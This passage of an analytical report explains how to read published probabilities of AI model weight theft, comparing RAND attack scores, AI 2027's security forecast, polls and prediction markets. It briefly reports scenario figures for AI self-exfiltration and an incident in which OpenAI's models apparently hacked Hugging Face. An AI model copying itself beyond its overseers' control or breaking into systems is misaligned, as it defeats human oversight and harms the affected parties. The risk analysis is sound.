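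Experts give a range for each part of the estimate, and a computer draws from those ranges many times to produce a range for the total. This is better than multiplying single guesses because readers can see how uncertain the result is. To check their reviewing process, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a security expert, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that the expert was paying attention, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

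They also acknowledge that their method does not account for any link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier targets should attract more attackers. The effect can be large. Suppose that half of all developers are well defended and face five attempts a year with a 1% chance each, while the other half face 25 attempts with a 5% chance each. The average developer then suffers 0.65 successful attacks a year. Multiplying the average number of attempts (15) by the average chance of success (3%) gives only 0.45.

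### Which conversions are safe

| Conversion | What it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's rate to its annual probability | A steady rate and few repeat events | Safe if the event is rare |
| Each firm's rate to the expected number across all firms | The rates | Safe, even if campaigns hit several firms |
| One year to five years | Attackers and defences that don't change much | Needs an assumption |
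| One firm to at least one firm in the industry | How often a campaign hits several firms | Needs an assumption |
| Footholds to thefts | Stage ratios for the same attackers and similar defences | Needs an assumption |
| Actual thefts to publicly confirmed ones | The chance that a theft becomes public in time | Needs an assumption |
| One attempt to a year | The number of attempts | Impossible if nobody knows the number |
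| A count of incidents to a rate | A list of firms and dates | Impossible without the list |
| Stolen "secrets" to stolen weights | A breakdown of what the thieves took | Impossible without the breakdown |
| Share of firms ever hit to an annual rate | The period covered and at least one firm that escaped | Impossible if the share is 100% |

In the last row, if all five firms have had an intrusion at some point, the conversion formula takes the logarithm of zero and gives an infinite rate. An analyst would have to work out the rate from the dates of the individual cases instead.

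When a conversion needs an assumption, it's best to do it twice, with the most and least favourable values that seem plausible, and publish both results. Some conversions have limits that hold whatever the assumption. The chance of a theft at one or more firms can't be lower than the chance at the most exposed firm, or higher than the sum of the chances at all of them. In the example, each of the five firms has a 4.9% chance over five years, so the industry figure must lie between 4.9% and 24%, however the campaigns are related.

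## Checking published probabilities of weight theft

Published probabilities of model weight theft range from 1% to more than 80%. Hardly any two refer to the same event, so they can't all be read as the chance that somebody steals a frontier model. To interpret a figure, an analyst has to specify all seven parts of its definition, including any that its source leaves out.

### RAND's grades and scores

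RAND (2024) sorted attacking operations into five grades of operational capacity, which several later estimates also use.

| Grade | Roughly equal to | Time spent | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | One capable professional hacker | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million |
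| OC4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources behind them | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of publicly known methods | Several years | $1 billion |

Grades apply to operations rather than groups, so a skilled gang that sends out an untargeted attack is running an OC2 operation, even if it could manage OC3. Insiders have far less money and expertise than the other OC3 attackers, but they start with access. RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates because robust defence against either takes about the same investment.

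RAND then gave each of 38 attack methods a score from 1 to 5 for each grade. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means over 80%. These are six of the methods:

| Attack method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, such as phishing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
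| Bribing or recruiting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting into a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Distilling the model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover of the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Anyone quoting a score needs to know how RAND defined success. Each score assumes one operation against an average tech company that has only basic, widely available security, plus any particular defence the method targets, such as tamper-resistant hardware. RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker steal the weights, even if several steps remained. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions didn't count unless it brought the attacker closer to the weights.

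The chance also allows for the possibility that the company doesn't have the weakness, that the attacker can't exploit it, or that the attacker decides it isn't worth the cost and risk.

This definition covers most of the seven parts. The stage is any useful advance towards the weights, and the unit is one operation. The definition sets no time window, although the scores describe what was feasible in 2024. It also sets no standard of proof, because the experts judged what an attacker could do, not what anyone would detect.

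The actor is less clear, and this part of the definition fails the clarity test. In its note to the scores, RAND refers to "a single arbitrary actor" from the grade, but in its fuller explanation it says that the scores represent the most capable actor in the grade. Those could be very different, especially for OC3, which might include both a famous ransomware gang and a disgruntled employee.

### From a score to an annual risk

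The 5 for social engineering under OC4 means that an operation, once launched, has at least an 80% chance of succeeding against an average tech company, which presumably has weaker security than a frontier developer. Tricking one employee out of a useful password would count as a success, even if the weights were untouched. Because an OC4 operation lasts about a year, a newspaper could easily misreport the score as at least an 80% chance that a foreign state will steal a developer's weights in any given year.

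The headline would conflict sharply with the public record. An 80% chance per year is a rate of about 1.6 thefts per firm-year. At that rate, the six developers examined earlier would have suffered about 37 thefts in their 23 firm-years, whereas the record has none. Some thefts may have stayed secret, but it is hard to believe that 37 did.

A score of 1 covers any chance of success from zero to 20%, so the annual risk could still be high. If ten independent operations a year each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, compared with 1% if each has a 0.1% chance. RAND uses the scores mainly to decide which defences a company needs against each grade of attacker, and treats a method as feasible for a grade if it scores above 1. The bands are suitable for that purpose but too broad for estimating the rate of a rare event.

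Multiplying scores doesn't give the chance of a complete theft either. Social engineering, expanding illegitimate access and finding less secure copies of the data all score 5 under OC4, so multiplying them gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Each score already includes the attacker's ability to carry out any other attacks the method depends on, so this counts some steps twice. It also ignores that an attacker who fails with one method might switch to another.

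The scores for states are also the least certain. RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the methods. It described the result as a "conceptual 'center of mass'" of their opinions, not a mathematical average. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Many experts with a national security background said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on detected attacks would be too low.

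Scores are most useful for comparison with others in the same study. They support the conclusion that a criminal syndicate is more likely to succeed by bribing an employee than by getting into an isolated network. Comparing them with scores in the later RAND study of algorithmic insights is riskier, even though both studies use a scale of 1 to 5, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted experts' combined yes-or-no ratings to that scale. A 4 in their study may therefore mean that most experts thought an attack feasible, not that it has a 60% to 80% chance of working.

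### What "robust" means in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following few years. Its security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), defines levels of protection for model weights, which match RAND's five grades. For example, a developer is at level 3 if it can "robustly defend", meaning with a 95% probability, against an OC3 attempt to steal a frontier model's weights in under two months.

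This is much closer to a usable theft probability than a RAND score is. The stage is weight theft, the victim is one developer, and the unit is one attempt of a known grade. It needs no standard of proof because a theft counts whether or not anyone notices it.

A 95% chance of withstanding one attempt means a 5% chance of theft. If attackers of that grade made six consecutive two-month attempts, the chance of at least one theft in the year would be 1 − 0.95^6, or 26%, assuming the attempts were independent. If all six depended on the same hidden flaw, the chance could be as low as 5%. If two groups each made six independent attempts, the chance would be 46%. A developer could therefore meet the definition of "robust" and still be quite likely to lose its weights within a few years.

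The number of attempts is missing and easy to get wrong. RAND wrote that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. Dean summarized this as "Over 100 such operations executed per year globally", which turns a capability into a count of actual operations. Neither version gives the number of operations that target AI developers.

The two-month window is also ambiguous. An OC4 operation takes about a year, so if the window includes the break-in, a developer could pass the test merely because states work slowly. The window may instead cover only the copying. Dean's table supports this reading for December 2024, where it lists a one-terabyte model and a required transfer rate of half a terabyte a month, so copying would take two months. But for December 2025 it lists four terabytes and one terabyte a month, so copying would take four months. An analyst should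 check which reading a forecaster means before using the 5%.

Dean expected the leading US company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain, to reach level 3 by December 2026. This implies that an OC4 attempt would have more than a 5% chance of succeeding, because otherwise the company would be at level 4, but it can't be converted into a chance of theft by a state. The scenario also has China stealing OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, but Dean attaches no probability to that event.

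The supplement also includes figures for "self-exfiltration", in which an AI model copies itself to any storage outside the locations its overseers intended. For OpenBrain's best model, the chance of success rises from 4% in August 2027 to 30% in December. This appears to be the chance that an attempt works, not the chance that a model tries. A copy in another of the company's own data centres would count, although the company would still control it and nobody would have stolen the weights.

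### When 78% isn't a probability

Dean also reports a poll from an AI security workshop in Berkeley on 16 November 2024. Of the 30 participants, 27 responded to the statement that a state would "most likely steal" a frontier model's weights from a US company before 2030. Twenty-one agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed.

The 78% is the share of respondents who agreed, and reading it as the chance of theft repeats the confusion over the LEAP survey. The poll doesn't show how confident anyone was. Suppose the neutral respondents thought the chance was 50% and those who disagreed thought it was 10%. The average estimate across all respondents would then be 51% if everyone who agreed thought the chance was 55%, and 82% if they all thought it was 95%.

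The event is quite clearly defined: a state steals frontier weights from any US company within a period of just over five years. At a steady rate, the two averages would mean a chance of about 13% or 28% a year for the whole US industry, and less for any one developer. The sample is the larger problem, because people who attend a workshop on AI security may be better informed about theft than most, but they have also chosen to work on it, probably because they find it worrying.

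A smaller poll in January 2025 did ask for probabilities. Dean reports that ten participants gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out in under a month if a state stole frontier weights from the US in 2027. This probability is conditional on a theft, so it belongs in the chain of conversions, not beside the estimates of theft. It also covers only what the government would know, and the government might not make that public.

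*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey of senior US officials and experts that closed days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Over half said that the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI was at or above the level they found acceptable. A respondent could give that answer whether they thought the risk was 1% or 50%, so it can't be converted into a probability that a model will copy its own weights.

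### Three forecasting questions

*Will the model weights of any AI system...*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, asks whether anyone will steal or leak weights from a frontier AI lab before 1 January 2030. This event is broad because it includes leaks, which have happened before, and because "any AI system" could mean an old or minor model that few people would want.

In December 2024, when the question had six forecasters, Metaculus displayed 57% and 65%. The labels beside these numbers refer to an individual's forecast and their guess at the crowd's median, so neither number should be quoted as the crowd's view. Even a clear median of six forecasts would be weak evidence.

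Manifold is a site where people bet play money, and a market's price serves as its probability. On 9 May 2026, the site's market *Will a major AI lab announce...* stood at 41%. It pays out if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack before 2027 and believes that the attackers stole the weights of one of its proprietary models. Only attacks that took place after the market opened count. Judging by a comment from spring 2026, it opened around late 2023.

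The market therefore has a window of about three years for the attack and a fixed deadline for the disclosure. If Tamarack, the invented developer that lost its weights in December 2024 and disclosed it in February 2026, were one of the four labs, its case would count.

| Case at one of the four labs | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Attack in 2024, disclosed in 2026 | Yes |
| Attack in November 2026, disclosed in February 2027 | No |
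| The lab believes that thieves took the weights but can't prove it | Yes |
| A government reveals the theft and the lab stays silent | No |
| An employee walks out with a copy | Doubtful, since this may not be a "cyberattack" |

The price is not the chance of a theft before 2027, because of the second row. It could be well below that chance if labs usually take a year to discover and disclose a theft. The price is also not the chance of a theft in 2026, because of the first row.

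The price deserves little weight because the market had only 36 traders, and a single bet of 78 mana moved it from 43.3% to 39.6%. The apparently automated account that placed the bet put the chance at 18%. An earlier comment, probably from the same account, gave an estimate of 25% and cited *AI 2027* as modelling China's theft in 2027, not 2026. Citing it this way treats the date of an event in a story as a forecast.

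The 41% also looks too high when converted to a rate. With 237 days left, it implies 0.81 disclosures a year, or 0.20 for each of the four labs. The interval estimated from the public record ran from zero to only 0.16 weight thefts per firm-year. The comparison isn't exact, because a disclosure in 2026 could concern a theft from an earlier year, and attackers may have become more capable. Still, traders would need a good reason to expect disclosures at a rate that the record makes unlikely.

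Even a sound price from May would be out of date by December. If the chance of a disclosure is the same each day and none has happened, a probability of 41% on 9 May falls to about 6% by 5 December, when 27 days remain. Anyone quoting a forecast with a fixed deadline should give the date of the forecast as well as the deadline.

The third question, Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed...*, is about theft from a frontier developer before 2030. Its probability was 50% on 16 December 2025. Only three people had traded, with 107 mana between them, so the figure may be little more than a starting price.

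The definition, however, is the most complete of the three. The actor must have a Russian connection and be sophisticated, though it need not work for the state. The developer must have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train the stolen model. The thief must take the complete weights or a checkpoint from at least 70% of the way through training. A government's attribution, a corroborated statement from the victim or a security firm, or a detailed press investigation counts as proof. The theft and its attribution have separate time windows, so a theft from before the market opened counts if somebody attributes it to Russia in time.

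### Applying the subset test

These forecasts can't be averaged, but some of them can be checked against each other. If every case that counts as event A also counts as event B, then A is a subset of B, and:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

The last factor can't exceed one, so A can't be more likely than B. A later deadline, a longer list of firms or a weaker standard of proof makes an event broader, which can raise its probability but can't lower it.

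Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI...* shows the rule at its simplest. It asks whether anyone will exfiltrate a model trained with more than a stated number of computing operations before a stated year. Two of its versions use the same number, "10e32", with the years 2036 and 2040. The forecast for 2040 must be at least as high, because any theft that qualifies by 2036 also qualifies by 2040. For most other pairs of versions, the number rises along with the year, so neither event contains the other. (Forecasters might also disagree about the number itself. In standard notation, 10e32 means 10^33, but many people write it when they mean 10^32.)

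A publicly attributed Russian theft before 2030 would also count as a theft or leak before 2030, unless it happened before the Metaculus question opened. The forecasts pass the test because the 50% probability of a Russian theft is lower than both probabilities of any theft or leak, 57% and 65%. If the market about Russia had stood at 70%, either at least one of the figures would have been wrong or the forecasters would have had different information.

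Passing the test doesn't make the figures plausible. Dividing 50% by 57% gives 88%, and dividing it by 65% gives 77%. Somebody who believed both forecasts would have to think that, if any frontier lab loses any weights by theft or leak, there is about a four in five chance that at least one case will be a theft publicly attributed to Russia. That leaves very little probability for outcomes involving only leaks, insiders acting for themselves, other countries or unidentified thieves, so the 50% is probably not a meaningful estimate.

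The disclosure market is also consistent with the Metaculus question, because its event is narrower in almost every way and its probability, 41%, is lower. But it can't be tested against the market about Russia. The disclosure could concern a thief from any country, while the attribution could come from a government, be made after 2026, and concern a developer outside the four. Neither event is a subset of the other, so either could have the higher probability without contradiction.

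The workshop poll is almost as hard to compare. A theft by Russian intelligence from a US company would count as theft by a state, but the market about Russia also covers thefts by criminals and thefts from developers in other countries. The subset test works only if every case that counts under the narrower definition also counts under the broader one, so it is worth looking for a counterexample. The test also requires forecasts from about the same date, since news can raise the chance of every version of an event.

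### Estimates for a single model or incident

A newer estimate concerns a theft that may already have happened. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"...* asks whether the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face intrusion copied out any of OpenAI's weights. Fourteen forecasters put the chance at 7% in September 2026. The intrusion was sophisticated, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it required at least three previously unknown security flaws. But OpenAI's account reports no copying of weights.

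The 7% is the chance that the models copied weights multiplied by the chance that somebody confirms it in time. If the chance of confirmation is one half, the chance of copying is 14%. The word "any" also makes the asset very broad, because it could include an old model or one that OpenAI had already published. The figure can't be used as an annual rate of theft, because it covers a single incident that forecasters selected for being unusual.

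An older Metaculus question, *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model...* (2022), is equally narrow. It covered only whether a leak or hack would make one particular model public by the start of 2023. The community forecast, from 57 forecasters, was 1%, and it didn't happen. That outcome is weak evidence of the forecasters' accuracy, because an event with a 10% chance usually wouldn't happen either. The question also excludes theft by a state that keeps the model secret, which is the case that worries governments most.

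### The figures side by side

| Figure | What must happen | Victim and unit | Time window | Proof | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, score of 5: over 80% | An operation of a given grade gets closer to the weights | An average tech company, per operation | None; judged in 2024 | None | Other scores in the same study |
| Dean, "robust": 5% chance of theft | An attempt of a given grade takes a frontier model's weights | One developer, per attempt | Under two months | None | Other chances of theft per attempt, for the same grade |
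| Dean, workshop poll: 78% agreed | A state steals frontier weights | Any US company | November 2024 to the end of 2029 | None | Other polls with the same wording |
| Metaculus, stolen or leaked: 57% or 65% | Anyone steals or leaks any model's weights | Any frontier lab | Until the end of 2029 | Unclear | Narrower events, which can't be likelier |
| Manifold, disclosure: 41% in May 2026 | A cyberattack takes proprietary weights and the lab discloses it | Any of four labs | Attack from about late 2023; disclosure by the end of 2026 | The lab's own belief | Disclosure forecasts from the same date |
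| Manifold, Russia: 50% | A sophisticated Russian actor steals weights and somebody attributes it | Any large frontier developer | Theft and attribution by the end of 2029 | Public attribution by an authoritative source | Broader events with the same deadline |
| Metaculus, July 2026 incident: 7% | OpenAI's own models copied out any of its weights | OpenAI, one incident | Confirmation by the end of 2026 | Confirmation | Other estimates about the same incident |
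| Metaculus, 175B model: 1% | A leak or hack makes the weights public | One model | May to December 2022 | Public availability | Leak forecasts for single models |

Each row gives a different kind of number, and none gives the chance that a particular frontier developer will have its weights stolen next year. The per-attempt figure comes closest, but using it would require an estimate of how many attempts the developer will face.

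These questions will expose most false comparisons:

- Is the number a probability, a score, or a share of people who agreed with something?
- How far must the attacker get, and do leaks or distillation count?
- Does it cover one developer, or any developer on a list?
- Is it per attempt, per year, or for the whole period up to a deadline?
- Is a secret theft enough, or must somebody announce, confirm or attribute it, and by when?
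- Who made the estimate, how many of them were there, and on what date?
- Is there a broader event with a lower published probability?
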